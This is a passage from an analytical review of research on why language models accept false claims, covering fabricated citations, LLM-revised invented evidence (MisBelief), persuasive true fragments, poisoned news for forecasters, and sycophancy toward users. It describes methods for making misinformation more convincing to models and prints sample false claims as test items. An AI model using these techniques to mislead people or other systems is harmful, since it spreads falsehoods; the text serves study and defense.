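When a prompt claimed, without citing a source, that a Canadian filmmaker created Darth Vader, GPT-4o-mini replied that George Lucas is American. When the prompt attributed the claim to analysts at the Associated Press, the model clearly accepted it, writing about the "Canadian filmmaker George Lucas". Other replies are harder to classify because the prompts were statements, not questions, and a model might reasonably restate what a source supposedly said. GPT-4.1 was also an imperfect judge, with an accuracy of 75.2% on a separate hallucination test.

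The larger limitation is that every claim was false, as in the Lancet study, so the results cannot show whether the models became worse at telling true claims from false ones.

Khurana and colleagues addressed this with AuthorityBench, a benchmark of 220,564 prompts covering general knowledge, science, law and medicine. The example below shows the benchmark's four combinations of claim and citation. Everything in it is invented except the 1922 article.

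| | Real citation | Fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | According to Banting and Best (Journal of Laboratory and Clinical Medicine, 1922), the hormone that lowers blood sugar is insulin. | According to Oakes et al. (Journal of Cardiac Prescribing, 2026), the hormone that lowers blood sugar is insulin. |
| False claim | According to Banting and Best (Journal of Laboratory and Clinical Medicine, 1922), the hormone that lowers blood sugar is glucagon. | According to Oakes et al. (Journal of Cardiac Prescribing, 2026), the hormone that lowers blood sugar is glucagon. |

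A model should confirm both claims about insulin. It might add that it does not recognize the Oakes article, but insulin is still the correct answer. It should reject both claims about glucagon, which raises blood sugar. In this design, "real" means only that the publication exists, so Banting and Best's article counts as real even if it does not support the claim. Each claim also appears without a citation, for comparison.

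The design can show whether citations make a model more trusting or more suspicious. If they simply made it more trusting, it would make fewer errors on insulin and more on glucagon. More suspicion would have the opposite effect.

### How a fake citation can discredit a true claim

The table gives the error rates that Khurana and colleagues report for seven models on a balanced subset of about 15,000 prompts.

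| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, fabricated citation | False claim, no citation | Effect of a fabricated citation on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 39.9% | Fewer errors |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 21.0% | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 17.0% | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 11.2% | More errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | 21.5% | More errors |
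| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | 42.2% | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 19.4% | Little change |

Fabricated citations raised errors on true claims in every model. The paper reports increases of 22 points for Llama, 20 for GPT 5.4 mini and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For three of the models, its figures differ by up to a point from the differences between the rates above. The paper also calls this the worst condition for every model, but its own figures show that Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2 made more errors on false claims with no citation.

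Fabricated citations reduced errors on false claims by 14 points for Llama and 6.5 for Claude, with GPT 5.4 mini in between. Because the models also did worse on true claims, the citations seem to have shifted their response criterion, making them less likely to accept any claim, true or false. Claude lost more accuracy than it gained, dropping 15 points on true claims and improving by 6.5 on false ones.

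With a citation added, the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both true and false claims, by up to 4.6 points on the false ones. Greater trust or suspicion alone would not raise both error rates, so the citation seems to have interfered with these models' ability to tell true claims from false ones.

One possible reason for suspicion is that half of the citations came from a different field than the claim. A model may reject a chemistry fact, for example, because the citation is to a law journal. Citations from another field were more disruptive in most combinations of model and field. When DeepSeek V3.2 judged legal claims, its error rate was 7.0% with legal citations and 35.7% with citations from other fields. But mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, because it made almost no difference to Claude, which still had one of the largest increases.

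Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models. For GPT 5.4 mini, the increase was 15.6 points with real citations and 19.6 with fabricated ones, so most of it came from having any citation at all.

The comparison between real and fabricated citations is unreliable for general-knowledge claims, where the effects were largest. Llama and Claude both had error rates of about 77–78% on true general-knowledge claims with fabricated citations. These claims come from a Wikipedia-based dataset that has no matching academic references, so the researchers took authors, journals and years from the other three fields. A "real" citation for a fact about a rock band therefore refers to a genuine but unrelated article. General-knowledge claims make up about a fifth of the benchmark, so they also affect the overall figures for real citations.

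It is also unclear what the errors were. The judge, Qwen3-8B, received each reply with the truth of the claim and details of the citation, and marked it as a hallucination or not. A reply that correctly said "insulin" but described the Oakes article as genuine might therefore have counted as an error. In FalseCite, Mao and colleagues told their judge to assess only the claim, yet it still marked replies as hallucinated when the source was wildly implausible. AuthorityBench does not separate denied facts from repeated citations. Errors also increased with real citations, which suggests that repeated fakes were not the only problem, but models may deny true claims less often than the table implies.

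A human check leaves this unresolved. Two researchers labeled 1,500 replies, and Khurana and colleagues report 90.7% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 0.83 is high. But both numbers may measure the researchers' agreement with each other rather than with the judge.

### Why rank mattered and prestige did not

The fabricated citations in AuthorityBench name 480 publication venues, sorted into four tiers of prestige based mainly on published journal rankings. Error rates differed by at most 3.7 points between tiers, and no model's error rate rose or fell steadily with prestige. The region suggested by an author's surname also made little difference. Citation format mattered more, with differences of 4 to 17 points. Opening with "According to" and the source tended to cause the most errors, while giving only an author and a year caused the fewest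 in six of the seven models.

This result is compatible with *Who Endorsed It?* because the two scales of prestige cover very different ranges. The labels "first-year medical student" and "board-certified physician" explicitly state a large difference in expertise. A model can use a journal's standing only if it recognizes the name, and even the lowest tier in medicine consists of journals in a published ranking. Comparing a journal with a personal blog would be fairer, but it would test the type of source more than prestige.

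How each experiment combines its results may matter even more. *Who Endorsed It?* reports right and wrong endorsements separately, and their effects go in opposite directions. Khurana and colleagues report the effect of prestige in fabricated citations overall and by field. If those figures combine true and false claims, a real effect could cancel out. For example, if citing an elite journal made a model 10 percentage points more likely to accept any claim, its error rate would fall by 10 points on true claims and rise by 10 on false ones, and the average of the two would not change. The flat result shows that prestigious citations did not make models more or less accurate overall, but it does not rule out that they made models more likely to accept claims.

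The tasks also use authority differently. In the exam questions, the endorsement picks out one option, and the endorser's rank is the only clue to whether the endorsement is reliable. In AuthorityBench, the model reads a complete statement that it can compare with what it knows, and the citation is a second thing that could be wrong. An article's author, journal and year give the model details to check, even if it can't look the article up, while a physician identified only by job title gives it none.

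Deference to authority therefore varies with the model and the kind of cue. Small open models defer when choosing between exam answers, and GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 defer when a note describes its source as verified, but Gemini-3.1-Pro does not. Citations made Llama 3.1 8B, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 less willing to accept claims, whether or not the claims were true. In the Tarvolin memo, Dr. Oakes's title and her article could have opposite effects on the same model. If the dose had changed, a strange-looking reference could lead a model to reject a correct warning.

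## Fabricated supporting evidence

A citation only points to evidence, but someone who invents a claim can invent the evidence as well. Suppose that the Tarvolin memo also contained these lines:

> At three hospitals, 14 of 210 patients on 40 mg fainted within a month, compared with 3 of 205 on 20 mg. A ward pharmacist explained that older patients clear the drug slowly, so 20 mg is enough for them.

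A model that can recall the usual dose can check the bare claim against it, but has much less to check the new lines against. Hospitals rarely publish such counts, nobody can look up a remark made on a ward, and the pharmacist's explanation is true of many real drugs. The lines may still be false even though the model can't disprove them.

Checking whether each piece of evidence is true would not always help, because true statements can also mislead. *TruthTrap*, by Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026), found that models used true but misleading hints when answering questions. In *Lying with Truths* (2026), researchers arranged true fragments about real rumors to suggest false conclusions. Their success rate reached 74.4% against proprietary models and 70.6% against open ones.

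### The MisBelief experiment

The largest test of invented evidence is MisBelief, which Wan and colleagues described in *The Facade of Truth* in January 2026. They had GPT-4.1 write three false claims based on each of 1,600 real news articles from eight fields, including health, sports and crime, for a total of 4,800 claims. The easy claims are obviously wrong, the medium ones mix accurate and invented details, and the hard ones subtly distort the article.

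GPT-4.1 also wrote three short pieces of evidence for each claim. It began with casual social media comments and revised them over five rounds in response to its own criticism. One false claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt phones and internet connections in Latin America. The draft evidence was a comment from someone surprised to hear this. After three rounds, the comment had become a report that local astronomers had explained the disruption on Chile's national television.

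The models then rated each claim from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Wan and colleagues count seven models, but two of these are Qwen-turbo with reasoning on and Qwen-turbo with reasoning off. The table gives average scores for the hard claims.

| Model | No evidence | Draft evidence | After one revision | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
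| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 3.80 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.55 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

The unrevised drafts barely changed the scores. At every level of difficulty, each model's average moved by 0.25 points or less, and GPT-5 became slightly more doubtful of the hard claims. Revising the evidence raised the scores, and the first revision produced most of the increase. A single piece of evidence that had gone through three revisions raised GPT-5's score by 85.4%, and additional pieces had less effect.

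Wan and colleagues conclude that evidence needs revision before it can mislead a model. However, many of the drafts were hardly evidence. A stranger's surprise is weak evidence about whether eclipses affect phones, so the models were right to ignore it. Revision also changed several features at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of a more professional register, more detail, added authority signals and the invented evidence itself. By the third round, the average item had grown from 22.7 to 50.6 words, and the share that named one of five major news organizations had risen from 0.8% to 26.5%.

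### The 93% increase

In the paper's headline result, scores for false claims rose by 93.0% on average. This figure is the mean of 21 percentage increases, one for each row of the table at each level of difficulty. The average absolute increase was about 1.6 points.

Percentages are a poor measure of these changes because the scale starts at 1. GPT-5's increase on hard claims, from 1.94 to 3.91, is 102%. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same change would be 210%. Percentages also exaggerate the effect on easy claims, which started with the lowest scores. GPT-5's score for these rose by 140%, but only from 1.19 to 2.86, which is below the middle of the scale.

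Average scores also don't show how often a model fails on individual claims. Without evidence, GPT-5 gave a score above 3 to 0.4% of the easy claims and 4.7% of the hard ones. With evidence revised three times, the shares rose to 37.0% and 74.4%.

The effect also varied by subject. GPT-5's average for hard health claims rose from 1.67 to 3.21, while its average for hard sports claims rose from 2.17 to 4.08. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models to be especially careful about health. Models may also have more relevant knowledge about health, since sports stories often concern results that nobody could have known in advance.

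Wan and colleagues also tested 250 false claims that GPT-4.1 had not written. They took these from existing collections of real misinformation, choosing ones that GPT-4.1 had recognized as false. Invented evidence raised GPT-5's average for these claims from 1.65 to 3.02 after three revisions.

### Reasoning and advice

Turning on Qwen-turbo's reasoning made it more accepting of false claims with revised evidence. Its acceptance scores rose by 23.1% on average, and by 0.6 to 0.7 points at each difficulty level. When the claims came without evidence, reasoning lowered the scores slightly. Reasoning therefore increased the effect of the evidence without making the model more accepting of false claims in general.

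This comparison involves only one model, but *Lying with Truths* also found that models specialized for reasoning were more susceptible. Wan and colleagues attribute their result to a preference for coherence over stored knowledge. A model that responds more strongly to evidence might do better when the evidence is genuine, but they did not test this.

They also asked models for advice on 800 questions, such as whether to get vaccinated, before and after adding the fabricated evidence. GPT-5's advice changed in 29% of cases and Qwen2.5-72B's in 37.6%. These rates do not apply to false claims in general, because Wan and colleagues selected cases in which GPT-5 had recognized the claim as false but accepted it after reading the evidence. The models also received their own explanations of their ratings when they gave advice, which may have made the advice follow the ratings more closely.

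The paper's introduction describes the 29% as cautious advice replaced by riskier advice, but the measure counts any change in meaning that GPT-5 judged substantial. Kanaan and colleagues used a more specific measure. For each topic, they decided in advance what harmful thing a false claim could lead a user to do, such as pay a fee or miss a deadline, and checked whether the model's reply told the user to do it.

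### When accepting invented evidence is a mistake

The main objection to treating MisBelief as a test of gullibility is that people also found its evidence credible. Two experts in misinformation detection rated 200 pieces, giving them an average of 3.79 out of 5 and judging 89.5% credible. A piece counted as credible if it scored at least 3, defined in the guidelines as somewhat trustworthy but not fully convincing. The experts were also asked to avoid search engines, so they had to rely on the text and their own knowledge, as the models did. If specialists find a report credible under these conditions, an ordinary careful reader may reasonably become more confident in the claim it supports.

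The models' instructions can also encourage them to rely on the evidence they are given. Wan and colleagues asked how much a model believed each claim "based on the provided evidence", so disregarding the evidence would have meant ignoring part of the question. Developers often want models to stick to the documents they receive, but this can be dangerous. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) gave models medical evidence that contradicted the facts, and argue that models put too much weight on being faithful to it.

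How far a reader should change their mind depends on how often such evidence accompanies true and false claims. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

> P(true | evidence) / P(false | evidence) = [P(true) / P(false)] × [P(evidence | true) / P(evidence | false)]

Suppose a reader initially gives the Tarvolin claim a 20% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 4). If hospital figures like those in the memo accompany 60% of true claims of this kind and 6% of false ones, the evidence multiplies the odds by 10 and the probability rises to 71%. If people instead invent such figures for 50% of false claims, the evidence multiplies the odds by only 1.2 and the probability rises to 23%. The reader cannot tell from the memo how common such inventions are.

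MisBelief contains no true claims with genuine evidence, although the news articles could have supplied them. It shows that invented evidence can greatly increase acceptance of false claims, even by GPT-5, but it can't show whether models respond more to invented evidence than to genuine evidence. As in the Lancet study, a model that accepts less may not have better judgement. Llama3-8B averaged 3.39 on hard claims, compared with GPT-5's 3.91, but it may just give less weight to evidence of any kind.

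Studies that test both reliable and fabricated information suggest that models respond strongly to each. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a University of Waterloo thesis, six models answered health questions after being given documents. Helpful documents brought their agreement with the correct answers close to the maximum, while deceptive documents written from scratch could reduce it almost to zero. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) tested 27 models and found that most could not effectively tell helpful outside information from harmful.

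As with endorsements from experts, some of this deference is sensible. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models follow a source's false answer more often when the source appears more accurate.

Accepting evidence is easier to call a mistake when a model has grounds for doubt and does not use them. For example, when GPT-4.1 reviewed the casual comment about the eclipse, it objected that eclipses do not directly affect phones or internet connections. When the evidence attributed the same idea to astronomers on television, GPT-4.1 called the disruption plausible, although it still recommended further verification. A television report from unnamed astronomers should not have changed its assessment of the physics this much.

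*Trust, but Don't Verify*, by Pradhan and Goley (2026), compares valid evidence with impossible evidence, which MisBelief does not do. Six models read a workplace discussion in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the others and supported its estimate with either valid or impossible statistics. In one impossible version, an analyst reported a retention rate with a confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data) only 0.06 percentage points wide. With 2,400 customers, the interval should have been more than 50 times wider.

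Pradhan and Goley measured the influence of the dissenting source with an index:

> SPI = (*ŷ* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

Here *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the dissenter's figure and *c* is the average of the other sources. If the others average 82%, the dissenter says 49% and the model answers 60%, the index is 0.67, meaning the model moved two-thirds of the way toward the dissenter. For Claude Opus 4.5, the index was 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. The gap was larger for GPT-5.4, at 0.48 and 0.58.

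Some of this influence was reasonable because the dissenter also described a sound method. But adding impossible statistics to that description increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. All six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the analyst's claim on its own, so they often failed to use what they knew. Their failure to spot another flaw, an impossibly small *p*-value in a marketing report, was mostly a lack of ability, since GPT-5.4 identified it in only 23% of reviews and the others did so less often.

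A model can also give evidence too much weight even if it has no reason to doubt that evidence. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) gave invented news articles to systems that forecast real events. Five articles supporting a "yes" answer raised Qwen2.5-7B's probability of "yes" by an average of 21.5 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for five neutral articles on the same topic. In one case, the forecast probability that China would lift its ban on Bitcoin by June 30 rose from 15% to 85% after the system read invented reports of a draft government directive. Even if the reports had been genuine, 85% would probably have been too high, because a draft directive is not yet a decision. Lu and Zhang also found large errors when genuine news pointed to the wrong outcome, which suggests that these small models give relevant news too much weight in general.

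### Warnings about the intent behind evidence

Because the revised evidence in MisBelief is hard to disprove, Wan and colleagues propose a defense that focuses on the purpose of the evidence. In Deceptive Intent Shielding, a second model, called the analyst, reads the claim and the evidence and explains how the evidence could change people's beliefs. The system places this explanation and a warning before the evidence. The table shows the results for hard claims with evidence revised three times.

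| Model rating the claim | No evidence | Evidence without a warning | Warning by Qwen2.5-72B | Warning by GPT-5 | Warning by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 | 3.51 | 3.37 | 2.81 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 | 3.59 | 3.49 | 3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 | 3.52 | 3.44 | 2.99 |
| Qwen-turbo | 2.03 | 4.05 | 3.45 | 3.36 | 2.71 |

Averaged across the three difficulty levels, warnings from GPT-4.1 lowered scores by 31.8%, those from GPT-5 by about 17%, and those from Qwen2.5-72B by 11.0%. Even with GPT-4.1's warnings, scores remained higher than without evidence.

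GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, and Wan and colleagues suggest that a model may be particularly good at recognizing deception similar to its own. If so, the defense would be weaker in practice, where nobody knows which model an attacker used. Alternatively, GPT-4.1 may have written blunter warnings.

The warnings described intent, but they also included ordinary fact-checking from memory. For example, one claim was that X-rays of a portrait had revealed Bonnie Prince Charlie, an eighteenth-century claimant to the British throne, to be a woman in disguise. The warning pointed out that the invented X-ray analysis used the authority of science to persuade, but it also stated that the claim had no credible historical support and that the evidence was probably fabricated. Testing a warning that described only the intent would show how much the fact-checking contributed.

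The defense could well lower trust in honest advocacy too. Wan and colleagues told the analyst to issue a warning if the evidence implied that the claim was true, but genuine evidence for a true claim also does this. If Tarvolin's dose really had changed and the hospital figures were real, a doctor who sent the figures to colleagues to persuade them would meet the condition for a warning.

Their check that models can recognize intent does not resolve this, because recognizing that a text supports a claim is much easier than recognizing that it is deceptive. GPT-5 classified about 99% of the invented evidence as direct or indirect support for the corresponding claim, but it would presumably classify a genuine clinical trial the same way.

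Wan and colleagues did not test the warnings on true claims. Related interventions have made models trust accurate information less. Pradhan and Goley found that telling models to check statistics also reduced their reliance on valid ones. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, found that teaching Gemini 2.5 Flash common persuasion strategies, with no further guidance, lowered its belief in true claims but not in false ones.

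The benefit to human readers is also uncertain. Experts rated the warnings' usefulness at 4.22 out of 5 on average, but Wan and colleagues did not measure whether the warnings improved anyone's judgement. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) cites an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues in which fact-checks written by a language model sometimes made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

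## Explanations of why models accept such claims

At least five explanations could account for these results. They are compatible, so several may apply to the same answer, but they rest on different premises and lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Premises | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Style was a fair guide to truth in the training text | Polished texts contained fewer false claims, and models learned this | A formal style makes true and false claims more acceptable, and different training data could reverse the effect |
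| Developers train models to use their context | Training rewards answers that follow the document provided | Models follow any relevant document, polished or plain, and do so more after this training than before it |
| Developers train models to go along with users | Training rewards replies that satisfy the user | The same false text has more influence when the user provides it |
| Reasoning elaborates premises instead of testing them | A model's reasoning starts from what the document states | Reasoning first makes a model more likely to accept a false document |
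| Provenance is missing from what models read | Neither the training text nor the context reliably shows where a claim came from | Models would discount unreliable sources if they had labels and had learned what the labels meant |

### Style as a guide to truth

Trusting good writing can be reasonable when true claims are more likely to be polished than false ones. By Bayes' rule, as with the invented hospital figures, the posterior odds that a claim is true equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which here is P(polished | true) / P(polished | false).

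Suppose, for illustration, that a claim has a 20% chance of being true before anyone considers its style, and that 80% of true claims are polished but only 20% of false ones are. The prior odds are 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so a polished claim has a 50% chance of being true. Now suppose polish becomes easier to produce, perhaps because anyone can have a language model rewrite a rumor, and 75% of false claims have it. The likelihood ratio falls to 80/75, or about 1.07, and a polished claim then has only about a 21% chance of being true.

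| | Chance that a polished claim is true | Chance that a plain claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of false texts are polished | 50% | 6% |
| 75% of false texts are polished | 21% | 17% |

A model that learned the first row and now reads texts from the second would trust the Tarvolin memo too much and dismiss the forum post too quickly.

*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) provides experimental evidence that models can learn associations of this kind. The researchers invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, such as two birthplaces and two employers. They wrote each set in a different style, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on both (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller collection of texts), and then checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability. If style made no difference, each version would have the higher probability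 50% of the time. The newspaper-style version had the higher probability 63.9% of the time against the style of a novel and 60.7% against social media, while newspapers and scientific reports were about equal. Correctly spelled versions had the higher probability 59.5% of the time against poorly spelled ones.

Li and colleagues think that models favor features found in texts that agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they began some texts with the names of invented newspapers and added other texts that supported one group of newspapers more than another. The model came to prefer new facts from the better-supported group. It even learned to prefer volumes of a single publication numbered below 1,000 when other texts supported those volumes. In another test, the model's preference for newspaper-style facts over novel-style facts disappeared when the researchers gave both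 equal support, and reversed when they gave the novel-style facts nine times as much.

This is causal evidence about which facts a model learns during training. It doesn't show that a model trusts a formal document in its context. Li and colleagues also did not train a model from scratch to find out where the original preference came from, and the preference was modest, at about 60 to 40.

Tests of style in context give this explanation less support. In experiments by Wan, Wallace and Klein, technical language and scientific references did not make models more likely to accept web passages. In AuthorityBench, fabricated citations made some of the models less likely to accept claims. However, Wan, Wallace and Klein also found that LLaMA-2 Chat slightly favored passages with low perplexity, meaning text that GPT-2 could predict easily. If polished prose is more predictable, style could affect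 acceptance even in a model that had not learned any connection between style and truth.

### Training to use the context

Developers have good reason to train models to rely on retrieved documents, since a retrieval system would be useless if its model ignored them. Researchers noticed early that this reliance could also lead models to accept false claims. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie et al., 2023) found that models were highly receptive to outside evidence that contradicted their parametric knowledge, but also favored information that agreed with it.

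In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model that continues text to follow requests. They took multiple-choice questions that a model could answer from memory and added a paragraph arguing for a wrong option. For example, one paragraph argued that the first US state was Virginia, not Delaware, because English colonists founded Jamestown there in 1607. The table shows how often models switched from the correct answer to the false one when the question and paragraph were in the same message.

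| Model | BoolQ, before and after tuning | Natural Questions, before and after | TruthfulQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.2%, 82.0% | 46.9%, 67.1% | 30.3%, 38.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1%, 84.9% | 44.7%, 88.2% | 21.9%, 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1%, 83.2% | 73.3%, 79.2% | 33.1%, 32.8% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 66.4%, 75.8% | 42.8%, 54.6% | 23.2%, 34.8% |

The rate rose in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The comparisons are imperfect because each rate covers only the questions that model could answer, and the untuned models needed a different prompt format. The task also asked for the correct answer "based on the document", so a model that had learned to follow instructions better would choose the false option more often even if it was no more likely to accept the claim as true.

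Han and colleagues tried a second prompt that told the models to use their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o's average rate fell by 69.1% and GPT-4o mini's by 20.1%. (The paper's main text gives these as percentage points, but GPT-4o's average had been only about 44%, so they must be relative changes.) Much of GPT-4o's apparent acceptance therefore came from following the first prompt. The four open models hardly changed, so either they could not recognize the false paragraphs or they ignored the new instruction.

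If models learn to use their context, relevance should matter a great deal. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) found that a context that mentioned the subject of the question was significantly more persuasive than one that did not, for at least 83% of the queries in every model tested. The difference grew with model size. A sensible reader would also give more weight to relevant text, because a text about a subject usually contains more information about it than a text about something else.

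Recent models appear to give their context too much weight even when it is genuine. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug makes a gene less active in a certain type of cancer cell. The models received up to 16 results from related experiments and gave a probability after each one. The weight that a model gives to result *k* is the change in its log-odds:

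> *w*ₖ = log[*p*ₖ / (1 − *p*ₖ)] − log[*p*ₖ₋₁ / (1 − *p*ₖ₋₁)]

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, as implied by the model's answers. Igoe and colleagues compared these weights with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true and summarized the relation as a slope, β. A model with a slope of 1 responds correctly on average, and one with a slope below 1 overreacts. At a slope of 0.5, for example, a model that quadrupled its odds after seeing a result should only have doubled them.

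Igoe and colleagues report that models overreact to evidence. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could rank likely hypotheses above unlikely ones, but their probabilities were no better overall than answering 50% every time. In the drug experiments, both also gave too much weight to broad summaries that were only indirectly relevant to the hypothesis. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a reward for accurate probabilities, and its updates came closest to being calibrated. Training can therefore reduce overreaction. The study contained no fabricated evidence, so it can't show whether the same training would help against an invented hospital report.

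### Why a known fact can give way

Training a model to use its context could explain why it gives up an answer it otherwise gets right, but not why it gives up some answers more easily than others. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) began with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Adding misleading context reduced its accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until several simulated colleagues gave Jacob Palis as the answer.

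Thirty correct answers show that P(*answer* | *question*) is high, but P(*answer* | *question*, *context*), the relevant probability when the prompt also contains other text, could still be low.

Xu and colleagues propose that a fact is more secure if the model also knows the facts around it. For each target question, they collected about eight related questions on average, covering things such as prerequisites and implications of the answer. They call their measure neighbor-consistency belief:

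> *S* = *p*₀ × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

Here *p*₀ is the share of attempts in which the model answers the target question correctly, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the shares for the *m* related questions. The second factor is a geometric mean, so one very low value can lower it sharply. Suppose a model always answers the target questions for two facts correctly. If it answers three questions related to the first fact correctly 90%, 90% and 80% of the time, the score is 0.87. If its rates for the second fact are 90%, 40% and 10%, the score is 0.33.

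The researchers then exposed four open models to two kinds of misleading context. One contradicted the right answer, and the other contained only true statements about a wrong answer, such as facts about Leibniz when the answer was Newton. They tested each model only on facts it had previously answered correctly every time. With one misleading item from a simulated colleague, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell by 25.7% on the facts with the lowest scores (the bottom 35%) and by 16.0% on those with the highest (the top 35%). For the other three models, the gap between these two groups was 10 or 11 points. These drops are much smaller than the fall to 33.8% in the first experiment, so 33.8% should not be treated as typical.

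The gap may exist because connected knowledge gives a model more grounds for rejecting a false claim. A model that has learned about Viana's career has several facts that point to him, while one that has memorized a single line has no other facts favoring him over the colleagues. But repetition in the training text could also explain the correlation. A model probably learns the surrounding facts best when a topic appears often, and that repetition might by itself make the target fact harder to override.

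A training experiment in the same paper shows that repetition of an answer is not enough to make a model keep it under misleading context. Xu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts it had not known. After training on paraphrases of each fact, the model answered 92.4% of the questions correctly, but only 30.9% under misleading context. They then trained it to give the same answers when other text surrounded the question, some about related facts and some general. Accuracy under misleading context was then 60.6%. Without that context it was 93.0%, about the same as before, so the two versions differed mainly in how they handled context, not in how well they knew the facts.

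However, such a model might also reject genuine corrections, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could entrench errors. They tested only facts that do not change over time, so the model was always right to resist the context.

Similar training could in principle put false facts into a model. According to Xu and colleagues' review of earlier work, facts a model learns through editing or fine-tuning are generally more brittle than those from its original training.

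### Training to go along with users

Han and colleagues tested whether it matters who supplies a false paragraph. They presented the same paragraph either in a separate message from the user or as an earlier message from the assistant, which is the model's own role in a conversation. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o switched to the false answer 55.6% of the time when the paragraph came from the user and 27.6% when it came from the assistant. Of the six instruction-tuned models, only Qwen2.5-7B was generally more susceptible to the assistant's version.

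Before instruction tuning, all four open models accepted the false answer most often when the assistant had supplied the document. This may be because an untuned model continues text in the most likely way, and an assistant that has just presented a document would normally go on to agree with it. After tuning, three of the four accepted the false answer most often when the user had supplied the document. This is good evidence that instruction tuning gives the user's messages more influence.

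These tests are weaker evidence that models accept claims to please people, because the user only passed on a document and never expressed an opinion about it. Tuning made the models more susceptible to the user's document in all twelve comparisons and to the assistant's in eight of them, so it did more than shift trust from the assistant to the user. A general tendency to use whatever is in the context explains this better than deference to users does. For most of the models, the gap between user and assistant also narrowed as the false text grew from one paragraph to three.

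Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, also cannot explain how GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 responded to endorsements, since both followed a "verified source" much more often than a user who claimed expertise. It more plausibly explains why a model accepts a memo that the user believes than why it accepts one it found through a search.

### Reasoning from a false premise

A model asked to reason before answering could question a document or work out what would follow if the document were true. MisBelief gave some support to the second possibility, since reasoning made Qwen-turbo more accepting of false claims only when they came with revised evidence.

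Xu and colleagues tested reasoning on a different task. They gave models misleading passages attributed to sources such as friends, blogs and academic papers, and compared answering directly, reasoning step by step before answering, and answering and then reconsidering in a second turn. The table shows the percentage by which accuracy fell after one misleading passage, for facts with the lowest and highest neighbor-consistency scores.

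| Model | Facts | Direct answer | Reasoning first | Reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bottom 35% | 20.5 | 25.9 | 20.9 |
| | Top 35% | 12.8 | 16.3 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Bottom 35% | 24.3 | 40.4 | 15.4 |
| | Top 35% | 14.6 | 33.9 | 9.8 |
| OLMo-2-32B | Bottom 35% | 19.3 | 22.6 | 14.5 |
| | Top 35% | 11.8 | 21.9 | 10.2 |

Reasoning before answering made every result in the table worse. It also made five of the six corresponding results worse when the misleading information came from simulated colleagues. Xu and colleagues describe the effect as unstable, partly because Qwen3's accuracy recovered somewhat when they added more misleading items.

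Reconsidering usually helped, which fits the idea that models need a separate step to question a premise. But the models had known the right answer to every question, so any prompt that made them abandon their first reply was more likely to correct an error than to cause one, which could also explain the improvement. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need questions on which the document was right and the model's memory was wrong.

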